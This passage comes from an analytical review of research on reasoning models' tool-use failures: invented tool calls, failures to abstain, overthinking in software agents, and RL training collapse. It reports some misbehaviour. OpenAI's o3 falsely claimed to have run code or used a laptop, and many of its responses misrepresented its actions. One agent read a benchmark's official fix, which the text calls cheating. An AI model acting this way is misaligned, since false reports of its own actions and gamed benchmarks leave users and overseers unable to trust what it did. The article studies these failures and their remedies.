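Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this explanation, although without tools. They trained four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models problems with essential information missing, such as finding the average of an unspecified set of numbers. After ordinary training, the Qwen model declined to answer 2% of these incomplete problems. In a second run, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the reply "I don't know" on those. After that run, the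 model declined to answer 90% of the incomplete problems.

The models in both runs were trained to reason before answering, so the difference came from what the training rewarded. Adding the unanswerable problems lowered the Qwen model's score by five points on GSM8K but did not lower it on MATH-500. If invented tool calls have the same cause, including a small share of tasks with missing tools in training might prevent much of the increase, though Yin and colleagues didn't try this.

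### Distilled models and thinking modes

Yin and colleagues also tested finished models from other developers:

| Models compared | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
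| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

The distilled models show the largest gaps, but neither was trained from the chat model it is compared with, so they may never have learned to report that a tool is missing. The Llama comparison is also uninformative about irrelevant tools, because the chat model already failed on nearly every request.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests distillation more fairly, although again without tools. It measures how often models decline to answer questions that have no good answer, such as those with false premises or missing details. DeepSeek's distilled 70B model declined less often than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the chat model it came from. NVIDIA found a five-point improvement in function calling for the same pair. A second reasoning model, s1.1, also declined less often than its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So distillation can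 make a model less likely to decline when it should, even if it doesn't make the model's function calls worse.

The Qwen3 comparisons measure only the effect of thinking while answering. Most of these differences are small for a test with 296 requests. For Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.362 \times 0.638 + 0.568 \times 0.432}{296}} \approx 0.040$$

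or 4.0 points, which gives a 95% margin of 7.9 points. The same calculation for all four differences gives:

| Model and test | Increase with thinking | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tool | 1.3 points | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, irrelevant tool | 20.6 points | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, no tool | 3.7 points | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, irrelevant tool | 4.1 points | 8.0 |

Only one increase is clearly larger than its margin. Because both modes answered the same requests, a paired test might detect smaller effects, but it would require the result for each request. The one clear increase may instead be due to the prompts, since Yin and colleagues used different distractor prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Only the reasoning version includes an instruction to think before calling a function.

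An appendix to the paper adds four more pairs, which strengthen the case:

| Chat model → reasoning model | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-2507, Instruct → Thinking | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507, Instruct → Thinking | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, Instruct → Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

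Six of these eight increases exceed their margins on the same unpaired test, though most only narrowly. All twelve differences, including the four from Qwen3, go in the same direction, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the models in these pairs are finished models whose training may differ in many ways, and R1 didn't start from the V3 chat model.

The 4B Thinking model, which often claimed here to use tools it didn't have, is the same model that Yu and colleagues found ignoring its code interpreter. A count of its tool calls would reveal that it neglected the interpreter, but would miss the false claims.

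Judging by the absolute rates, the rest of a model's training seems to matter more than thinking does. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models in the first table hallucinated on 5% to 9% of requests with no tool, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model with no long reasoning training, did so on 35%.

### What changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model trained on GSM8K. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these representations before and after training with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

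$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

Here $K$ is a table of similarities between the original model's representations of each pair of inputs, and $L$ is the same table for the trained model. HSIC measures how closely two tables vary together. A CKA of 1 means the pattern of similarities is the same before and after training, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

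CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests from SimpleToolHalluBench. Yin and colleagues call this a collapse of the tool representations and suspect that it was an unintended side effect of the mathematics training.

CKA measures how much the representations changed, so it can't show whether the change did harm. A model that learns something useful about tools will also represent tool requests differently. The experiment also lacks a third kind of input, such as translation requests. If the representations of those had changed as much as those of tool requests, the result would show only that training on mathematics changes the representations of mathematics inputs least.

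Results in the paper's appendix show that the size of the drift doesn't predict hallucination by itself. In the model trained on SynTool, CKA in the early layers fell to between 0.86 and 0.88 on both tool tasks and mathematics problems. This drop was smaller than the GSM8K model's on tool requests, yet the SynTool model hallucinated on 90% to 100% of requests. The two analyses used different tool inputs, so the comparison isn't exact.

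The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a response was correct or hallucinated. The probes worked best on the late layers of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Some probes there were right slightly more than 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This weak signal shows that activations differ between correct and hallucinated responses, but not that the differences cause the hallucination.

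Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, got a much stronger signal from a more specific measure. They removed the list of tools from a prompt, sampled ten responses and recorded which tool name the model used most. On average, the most common name appeared in 61% to 78% of responses, depending on the model. The models evidently default to particular tool names even when none are listed.

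Renaming the correct tool without changing what it did raised the rate of wrong or unavailable selections from 22.8% to 50.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across the main test set. A probe trained to detect a conflict between the expected tool and the available one predicted these errors. Llama chose wrongly on 19.6% of the fifth of inputs with the weakest conflict signal, compared with 81.2% of the fifth with the strongest.

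This suggests a more concrete explanation for some invented calls, in which the model relies on its expectation of the name instead of the list. Comparing models before and after reasoning training would be a useful test, but Qi, Tang and colleagues didn't do this. If the training strengthened these expectations or reduced the model's attention to the list, that would be better evidence of damage than a general drift in representations.

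### Tests of longer reasoning

No independent team appears to have rerun SimpleToolHalluBench. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) relates its findings to other work on when models should decline to answer, but doesn't repeat the experiments.

The closest independent test is by Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, who varied only the amount of reasoning before a call. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 200 BFCL items, each with two to four functions to choose from:

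| Reasoning tokens allowed | Correct | Invented a function | Chose the wrong function on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% |

A little reasoning helped the model pick the right function, but when it reasoned at length it called functions that did not exist. However, this was a small chat model that was not trained to reason at length, and with a 256-token limit it never stopped early. On one weather request, it called `photosynthesis.process`. This unrelated name suggests that the model had finished with the weather and started on a different problem, which the software then treated as its reasoning.

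Qi argues that the decline comes from bad reasoning rather than forced length, but the results for another small model, Phi-3-mini, raise some doubt. At the 256-token limit, Phi-3-mini stopped by itself on 68% of items, and its accuracy stayed above its score without reasoning. Models trained to reason learn when to finish, so the 18% figure is probably weak evidence about them.

In more recent models, the amount of reasoning seems to matter much less, at least for hallucination in general. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions about simulated worlds and found a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the highest setting tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting. These tests didn't involve tool calls, but they don't suggest that longer reasoning makes a well-trained model much more likely to invent things.

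### OpenAI's o3

The best-known reports of a model falsely claiming to have used tools concern OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

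OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported finishing tasks that it hadn't. When OpenAI disabled o3's browsing tools or made them return errors, it classed 61% of the model's responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning.

These reports resemble what happened to the ReCall model. OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools during its chain of thought, and Transluce tested it without them. Both models could have made false claims because they were used to having tools and had too little practice working without them. However, OpenAI hasn't published results for o3 from before its reasoning training, so the reports don't show that this training caused the problem.

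Yin and colleagues also cite o3's factual errors as a sign that better reasoning brings more hallucination. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions about people, compared with 16% for o1, but o1 is also a reasoning model. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and said the cause needed more research. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 hallucinated less often than the chat model GPT-4o (46% against 52%), according to the GPT-5 system card.

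### Remedies and their costs

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to repair the ReCall model. The first was to add a line to the prompt telling it not to use tools that weren't explicitly provided. When no tool was offered, the hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5%, which is within sampling error. In *AbstentionBench*, however, a prompt describing when to decline helped both chat and reasoning models. That prompt was more detailed, and those models hadn't just been through RL that always rewarded tool use.

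The other remedy was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Some pairs favoured admitting that a necessary tool was missing over inventing a result. Others favoured a correct call over an unnecessary refusal, so that the model wouldn't stop using tools.

| Model | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered | SynTool reward |
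|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| After RL, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO removed about 62% of the increase in hallucination but also about 48% of the gain in reward. Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off and write that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but one model and one set of preference pairs are too little evidence for that claim. Applying DPO after RL also means undoing behavior that the RL could have been designed to avoid.

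OpenAI changed the RL itself for GPT-5-thinking, o3's successor. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. Some tasks had broken tools, and others lacked an image that the user had asked about.

| OpenAI's test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
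| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| *AbstentionBench*, share of cases correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

GPT-5-thinking was also the more capable model, so developers can improve honesty and ability together. The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the impossible tasks. The gains were largest on tests that resembled the training and much smaller on *AbstentionBench*, which covers a wider range of questions. In conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI's automatic monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's.

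A remedy can also fail when the tools change. Qi, Tang and colleagues tested five existing methods for reducing tool hallucination on two models. The methods lowered the rate of wrong selections by 4 to 10 points with the tool descriptions used for tuning, but raised it by 2 to 9 points when the researchers renamed the correct tool. Every method did slightly worse than no remedy on average across six versions of the tool descriptions. The researchers' own method, which makes the model attend more to the tool descriptions when a probe detects a conflict, lowered the average rate of wrong selections by 23.7 points without further training.

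Rewarding shorter reasoning may also help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often identify missing information early in their chain of thought but keep going. In *AbstentionBench* too, models' reasoning included doubts, but they then gave a definite answer. Part of the problem may be that models fail to act on what they have already worked out.

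Developers can also have the surrounding software check each tool name against the list of registered tools and block any call to a tool that isn't on it. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that validating a call's arguments isn't enough, because an invented tool has no schema to check them against and a permissive validator lets the call through. A name check would have stopped a call to `photosynthesis.process`, but not the address in Foodville, where the model never wrote a call for the software to reject. To catch that, the software would have to compare what the model claims to have done with a log of the tools that ran.

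## Overthinking in agent tasks

An agent with working tools can predict what they would return instead of using them. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in software repair. They call it overthinking, which they define as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. The definition doesn't mention length, so an agent that thinks for a long time and then runs the tests isn't overthinking, but one that ends the task after two confident sentences may be.

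The study tested 19 models on bugs from SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, a framework in which an agent chooses its own actions, such as running a command or editing a file. The results cover 3,908 runs, although the paper's abstract gives 4,018.

### Scoring an agent's run

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 means that the agent always interacted with its environment, and 8 to 10 means that it relied completely on its own reasoning. Claude didn't see whether the fix had worked. It looked for three patterns:

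- In analysis paralysis, the agent writes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, the agent meets an error and then writes several actions in one message, without waiting for the result of each.
- In premature disengagement, the agent stops without checking, because it is sure that it has solved the problem or that it can't.

The scale doesn't penalise useless action. An agent that applies the same failing fix three times in a row scores 0 because it waits for feedback each time.

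Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. But 20 runs is a small sample. If the measured correlation were 0.8, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. The check also can't show whether Claude scores reasoning models and chat models equally accurately, which matters when comparing them.

### Did overthinking cause the failures?

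Models with higher average scores fixed fewer bugs:

| Type of model | Average overthinking score | Change in bugs fixed per extra point | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3.5 | −7.9 points | 0.89 |
| Non-reasoning | 2.2 | −15.9 points | 0.84 |

The fit is close, but the models differ in overall ability. In both the Qwen2.5 chat models and the Qwen models distilled from R1, smaller models had higher overthinking scores. A weak model will fix fewer bugs, and it will also meet more errors it doesn't understand, which gives it more chances to plan in circles or give up. Differences in ability could therefore produce the whole correlation even if overthinking caused none of the failures.

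Another experiment in the same study addresses part of this problem. OpenAI's o1, at low reasoning effort, fixed 21.0% of the bugs. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each bug and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, the share rose to 27.3%, and with three runs to 30.3%. The runs in each comparison faced the same bug, so its difficulty can't explain why the lower-scoring run was right more often. Running the model twice on each bug at low effort cost $800 in total, compared with $1,400 for one high-effort run on each bug, which fixed 29.1%.

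So the score helps predict success even after accounting for task difficulty, but this doesn't show that overthinking causes failure. In one example in the scoring prompt, an agent gets a 10 for announcing a fix and ending the task without applying it. That run fails by definition, however much the agent thought. If many high scores come from runs like this, choosing the run with the lower score mostly means discarding unfinished work. A single score per run can't distinguish these cases from runs in which the agent planned for too long.

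### The gap between reasoning models and chat models

The reasoning models' average score was about 1.6 times that of the other models. The paper's introduction says nearly three times, but its averages don't support that. The gap disappears between the most closely matched models. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 2.28, compared with 2.31 for Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model of the same size and family. DeepSeek-R1's score was similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

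The distilled Qwen models scored higher on average than the Qwen2.5 chat models, 6.7 against 5.0. But the distilled models also lacked the further training that the chat models had received, which would explain their trouble in OpenHands at least as well as their long chains of thought would.

Long thinking may not itself be the problem. At high effort, o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score than at low effort (2.4 against 2.8) and fixed more bugs.

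The largest change came from the calling format. When Cuadron and colleagues gave o1 at high effort native function calling, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. A large part of o1's apparent reluctance to act therefore depended on the format. Native calling may have led o1 to take one step at a time, or it may only have produced fewer messages that count as rogue actions under the scoring prompt. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, since native calling raised o1's score on BFCL's multi-turn items only from 36% to 41%.

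### Lazy reasoning in Qwen3

*D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) found a similar problem in tool-calling tests that compared Qwen3 with xLAM2, a family of models specialised for tool use. With thinking on, Qwen3 did better than both xLAM2 and Qwen3 with thinking off on parallel calls and on requests that no tool fits, but it fell far behind xLAM2 on tasks with several turns. On BFCL v3's multi-turn items, Qwen3-8B scored 33.0 and xLAM2-8B scored 69.1, while Qwen3-32B scored 43.1 and xLAM2-32B scored 67.1.

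Xu and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Qwen3-8B to each BFCL request and classified the thoughts in them as dividing up the task, reconsidering, checking or deducing. On multi-turn tasks, the model divided up the task very little and reconsidered a great deal. They call this lazy reasoning, and count a chain of thought as lazy if it has more than 300 tokens and more than three reflections, which they detect with keywords.

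One example comes from τ-bench's airline tasks. A customer wants to move a flight to the next day but doesn't know the reservation number. Qwen3-8B looks up the customer's profile, which lists two reservations, and it has a tool for reading the details of each. It writes several paragraphs about the missing number, then mentions the two reservations and the question of which one the customer means. It transfers the customer to a human without opening either reservation, though opening the first could have helped answer that question.

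Wrong answers with lazy reasoning made up 45% of all Qwen3-8B's answers on multi-turn tasks. This figure doesn't establish that lazy reasoning caused the errors, because it leaves out right answers with similar reasoning. In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on tasks that the model got right in exactly 10 of 20 attempts. On mathematics problems, right answers outnumbered wrong ones within a certain range of lengths. On multi-turn tool tasks, right and wrong answers had nearly the same lengths and numbers of reflections. Long and hesitant reasoning therefore didn't predict failure when the task was held constant. It looks more like a symptom of the model not knowing how to approach a task.

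Xu and colleagues think the model lacks a way to divide the task. To test this, they prompted Qwen3-8B to split each request into subtasks, then gave it those subtasks one at a time in place of the original request. Accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose substantially. In one case, the model had used 1,616 reasoning tokens on the full request. It used 799 on the three subtasks (367, 185 and 247), and the combined answer was right.

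The model could evidently write the necessary calls, so its weakness was in organising them. But giving it the subtasks one by one also makes the task easier, since it no longer has to keep track of what it has finished. Writing the desired reasoning directly into the model's thinking block reduced the accuracy of its calls to almost zero.

### The two-stage remedy

D-CORE trains the model to break tasks into subtasks by itself. In the first stage, called self-distillation, Qwen3 receives a request and a correct sequence of tool calls, and infers a list of subtasks from them. It then reasons through each subtask and makes the call. A program joins the pieces into one long answer and, if the calls match the correct ones, adds it to a set of 40,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

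After this stage the model's attempts were so alike that they often earned identical rewards, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The second stage therefore changes the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \min(\alpha H_{i,t},\ \delta) & \text{if } A_i = 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy at token $t$ of attempt $i$, which measures how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\delta$ caps it. High-entropy tokens include "but" and "perhaps", so the bonus brings back some of the reflection that SFT removed.

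| Model | BFCL v3 multi-turn | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| After GRPO alone | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| After self-distillation | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| After self-distillation and GRPO | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| After self-distillation and the modified GRPO (D-CORE-8B) | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| xLAM2-8B | 69.1 | 42.4 |

Most of the gain comes from self-distillation and the RL that follows it, whatever kind of RL is used. The entropy bonus raised one score by 2.4 points and lowered the other by 3.6, so the evidence that it helps is weak. RL without self-distillation had almost no effect, perhaps because the model seldom produced a well-organised attempt for the reward to reinforce.

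Wrong answers with lazy reasoning fell from 45% of all multi-turn items for Qwen3-8B to 6% for D-CORE-8B. Some of this drop occurred because D-CORE-8B made fewer mistakes overall, getting 36% of the items wrong compared with 67% for Qwen3-8B. If the same proportion of wrong answers had involved lazy reasoning, the figure would still have fallen to about 24%. The rest of the drop reflects a change in how the model reasons.

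It is harder to tell whether the model became more accurate because it learned to divide tasks. The 40,000 examples also gave it practice with multi-turn tool use, and some of their source material came from the project that produced xLAM2. Xu and colleagues didn't train a copy on the same calls without the lists of subtasks. Dividing the task also isn't enough if the divisions are poor. When the researchers trained a copy on subtasks that the model had worked out without seeing the correct calls or any worked examples, its τ-bench score fell from 29.0 to 20.3.

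Training on these examples carried over to other tests better than xLAM2's training did. On ACEBench, D-CORE-8B scored 75.2, Qwen3-8B 65.9 and xLAM2-8B 34.8. Qwen3's long reasoning thus seems to have been worth keeping, and further training could add what the model lacked. None of these comparisons includes Qwen3 before its reasoning training, so they don't show that reasoning training made it worse at multi-turn tasks.

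### Three routes from long thinking to failed tool use

An agent **acts too late** when it works out an answer in words and calls the tool only to confirm it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python this way, and the interaction collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw during training ends in the same habit. The tool initiation rate can still be high because the agent does make a call, but the result comes too late to inform its reasoning. In the extreme case, analysis paralysis, the agent hardly acts.

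**Replacing an observation with a guess.** In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks for a travel budget of 50,000 RMB, but the budget tool accepts only dollars. Qwen3-8B correctly reasons that it must convert the currency first. It then writes the conversion and budget calls in one message, using the placeholder `exchanged_value` for the dollar amount it doesn't have yet. D-CORE-8B makes the conversion call first, reads the result, 7142.86, and uses that number in the budget call.

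A model may also guess whether a tool will work instead of trying it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching. In another case, thinking led the model to put its own assumption into a search query, so it searched for support for the assumption instead of for the answer. With thinking off, the model sent a neutral query and succeeded in one call. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate how thinking can hurt, so the cases don't show how often it does.

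An agent can use its tools correctly and still fail because it fills its context before it finishes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model often repeated checks it had already made, which pushed many runs past its limit of 128,000 tokens. The problem was worst in MCP-Mark's tasks with GitHub, a site for hosting code, and Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser. More than 20% of the search tests also exceeded the limit, but DeepSeek doesn't blame self-checking for those, and web pages alone take up a lot of context. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, a method for managing the context raised the score from 51.4 to 67.6 without changing the weights.

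All three can produce the same low score, but researchers can usually tell them apart from the record of a run. It shows how much of the answer the agent had worked out before its first call, whether the values in later calls came from earlier results, and whether the run stopped at a limit. The three problems also need different fixes. A larger context would have helped DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the model that never tried to open the document.

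### More thinking in newer agents

Cuadron and colleagues studied models from 2024 and early 2025. Later researchers have mostly varied a single model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks. This tests whether thinking longer makes a model act less, but, like switching thinking on and off, it can't reveal lasting damage from reasoning training.

In recent agents, more reasoning effort usually leads to more interaction with the environment. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its average run grew from 14.7 turns at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high effort. It also looked for outside information more often. It found and read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Reading the fix is cheating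 on the benchmark, but it requires the agent to explore its environment.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found much the same with Kimi K3. Higher effort increased the number of turns on SWE-bench Verified but barely changed it on τ²-bench. The model also spent a smaller share of its reasoning drawing conclusions from what it already had, and a larger share looking things up, interpreting results and checking.

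It is less certain whether the extra work improves results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), high effort raised none of six models' scores on teamwork tasks by more than 5.7 points out of 100. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but did not rise further at the maximum setting. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. This difference could easily be chance, because the model lost eight tasks and gained five on a single run of each setting ($p \approx 0.58$). The benefit was large in the harder condition of *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where more effort raised the share of five-task episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 10% to 90%,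 over 20 episodes per setting.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the effect of changing Kimi K3's reasoning, which the overthinking study did not do for the models it examined. While Kimi K3 worked, a second model deleted any reasoning that repeated known information or added nothing, and Kimi K3 then chose its action based on what remained.

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
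| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the total) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Deleting the repetitive thinking did not raise success, as it should have if the repetition had been causing failures. The repetition mainly added expense. Deleting all of the thinking, however, substantially hurt performance. The deletions targeted wordiness, and a confident wrong guess can be short, so the result is better evidence about failures from running out of budget than about failures from guessing.

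Developers may be able to reduce overthinking through training. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to skip reasoning on turns where its earlier reasoning still covered the next action. The model used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens on four agent benchmarks than it did with ordinary training, with similar or better results.

Some current agents have the opposite fault and edit code that needs no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort. The difference is within the margin of error, so more thinking did not measurably increase or reduce the needless edits.

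## Malformed calls and training collapse

An agent can pick the right tool and arguments and still fail because the software can't read the call, a problem called format drift. In the San Francisco example, the model might get the function, city and date right but leave out the tag that closes the call or write half a sentence inside the JSON. The software would then run nothing.

*React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) describes a case involving DeepSeek-V3.2 and the coding tool Aider, which expects a bare file name on one line and the file's contents below it. On the file name line, the model wrote "Let's start with App.js:", a stray tag that closes a thinking block, and then the file name. Aider treated the whole line as the name and saved the code under it, which left the app without its main file.

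That error occurred once in a single response, but during RL, errors of this kind can spread until they make up nearly all of a model's output.

### From a valid call to an empty one

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, on 300 multi-turn questions from BFCL v3, 100 from each multi-turn category except the long-context one. The model earned a reward of 1 if it completed the whole conversation correctly and 0 otherwise.

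They sorted the models' outputs into four states:

- A healthy tool call has matching opening and closing tags around valid JSON.
- A healthy response is ordinary text with no call tags, followed by the token that ends the model's turn.
- A polluted output has pieces of the call format in the wrong place, such as an opening tag in the middle of a reply.
- A collapsed output is just an opening call tag and an end-of-turn token, or the end-of-turn token alone.

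Early in training, Qwen2.5 produced well-formed calls and responses and kept the two separate. Then fragments of the call format began to appear in its ordinary replies, and later it mostly produced the empty sequence. Qwen2.5's average score on the test questions fell from 3.5% before training to zero, and Qwen3's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

Hao and colleagues conclude that RL made the control tokens far too probable. Their counts show this but don't explain why the updates favoured those tokens. One possible reason is the way BFCL's scorer handles turns with something missing. Two thirds of the training questions had such a turn, and the scorer skips them. An empty call can't complete a task by itself, but a model could write one in a skipped turn, finish the rest of the task and earn the full reward. GRPO would then reinforce the empty call along with everything else in the attempt. Hao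 and colleagues didn't test this.

The models' failure to recover is easier to explain. Once nearly every output is empty, nearly every reward is zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The setup appears to use eight attempts per question, so if the success rate were 3.5% on every question, about three quarters of the groups of eight would contain no success ($0.965^8 \approx 0.75$). The penalty for drifting from the original model still applied, but its weight was only 0.0001.

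Tool RL doesn't always lead to collapse. *ProCredit* (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and tested them on BFCL before and after training. With ordinary GRPO, every score stayed within about a point of its starting value. The models already solved about 52% of the multi-turn items before training, so they probably had many more successful attempts to learn from.

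### The same weights in another format

The collapsed Qwen2.5 model had apparently not lost its ability to use tools. Hao and colleagues tested it on ACEBench with both the Qwen call format used in training and ACEBench's own format. It scored zero in the Qwen format but 24.75% in ACEBench's, almost the same as the untrained model's 26.0%.

This is strong evidence that the training did not erase the skill. Both tests used the same weights, so the model could still choose functions and fill in arguments, but it could no longer express those choices in one particular syntax. A forced-call test in that syntax might have made the whole skill seem lost.

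However, the result covers only simple tool use. In ACEBench's format, the untrained model and every trained version scored zero on multi-turn tasks. It is still unknown whether a model that could do multi-turn tasks would keep that ability through such a collapse.

### What supervised fine-tuning repaired

Hao and colleagues tried several ways of adding correct examples. All figures are average scores in percent, and the ACEBench columns are for Qwen2.5 only.

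| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, Qwen format | ACEBench, own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| SFT alone | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.25 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| RL alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

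SFT before RL prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5, but RL then added only half a point on BFCL and cut the model's ACEBench score in the Qwen format from 24.1% to 6.5%. Training can therefore look stable while the model gets worse at using unfamiliar tools.

Alternating RL with fine-tuning worked better. After each stretch of RL, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the questions it had failed on every attempt. In the last version, they also fine-tuned it on GPT-5-mini's analyses of what went right and wrong in its attempts. Simply putting a correct solution into each GRPO group did not work, leaving Qwen2.5 at 1.5% and Qwen3 at zero.

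The last column shows that SFT on BFCL solutions reduced Qwen2.5's score in ACEBench's format to zero, whereas GRPO raised it. The fine-tuned model could call tools only in the syntax it was trained on. Alternating SFT with RL recovered part of the loss, but even the best version scored less than half as much as the original model. A developer who controls the call format may accept that, but it would be a serious defect in a model released for use in other people's software.

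Qwen3 still collapsed when SFT came first, although it did well for part of the RL run. Hao and colleagues blame the prompt format. Their fine-tuning examples left out the empty thinking block that turns Qwen3's thinking off, while the RL prompts included it. They also removed the block when computing each update, so the update scored the model's output in a different context from the one that produced it. Qwen3's collapse may be due as much to this template handling as to RL itself, although the alternating methods avoided it.

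### Correct answers that become less likely

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied a different kind of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and a reward for the final answer, to answer factual questions with a search engine. All four models, a base and a chat version at each size, collapsed within 300 steps.

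GRPO should make correct attempts more probable. Deng and colleagues measured whether it did, using the change in an attempt's log-probability after training:

$$\Delta = \ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

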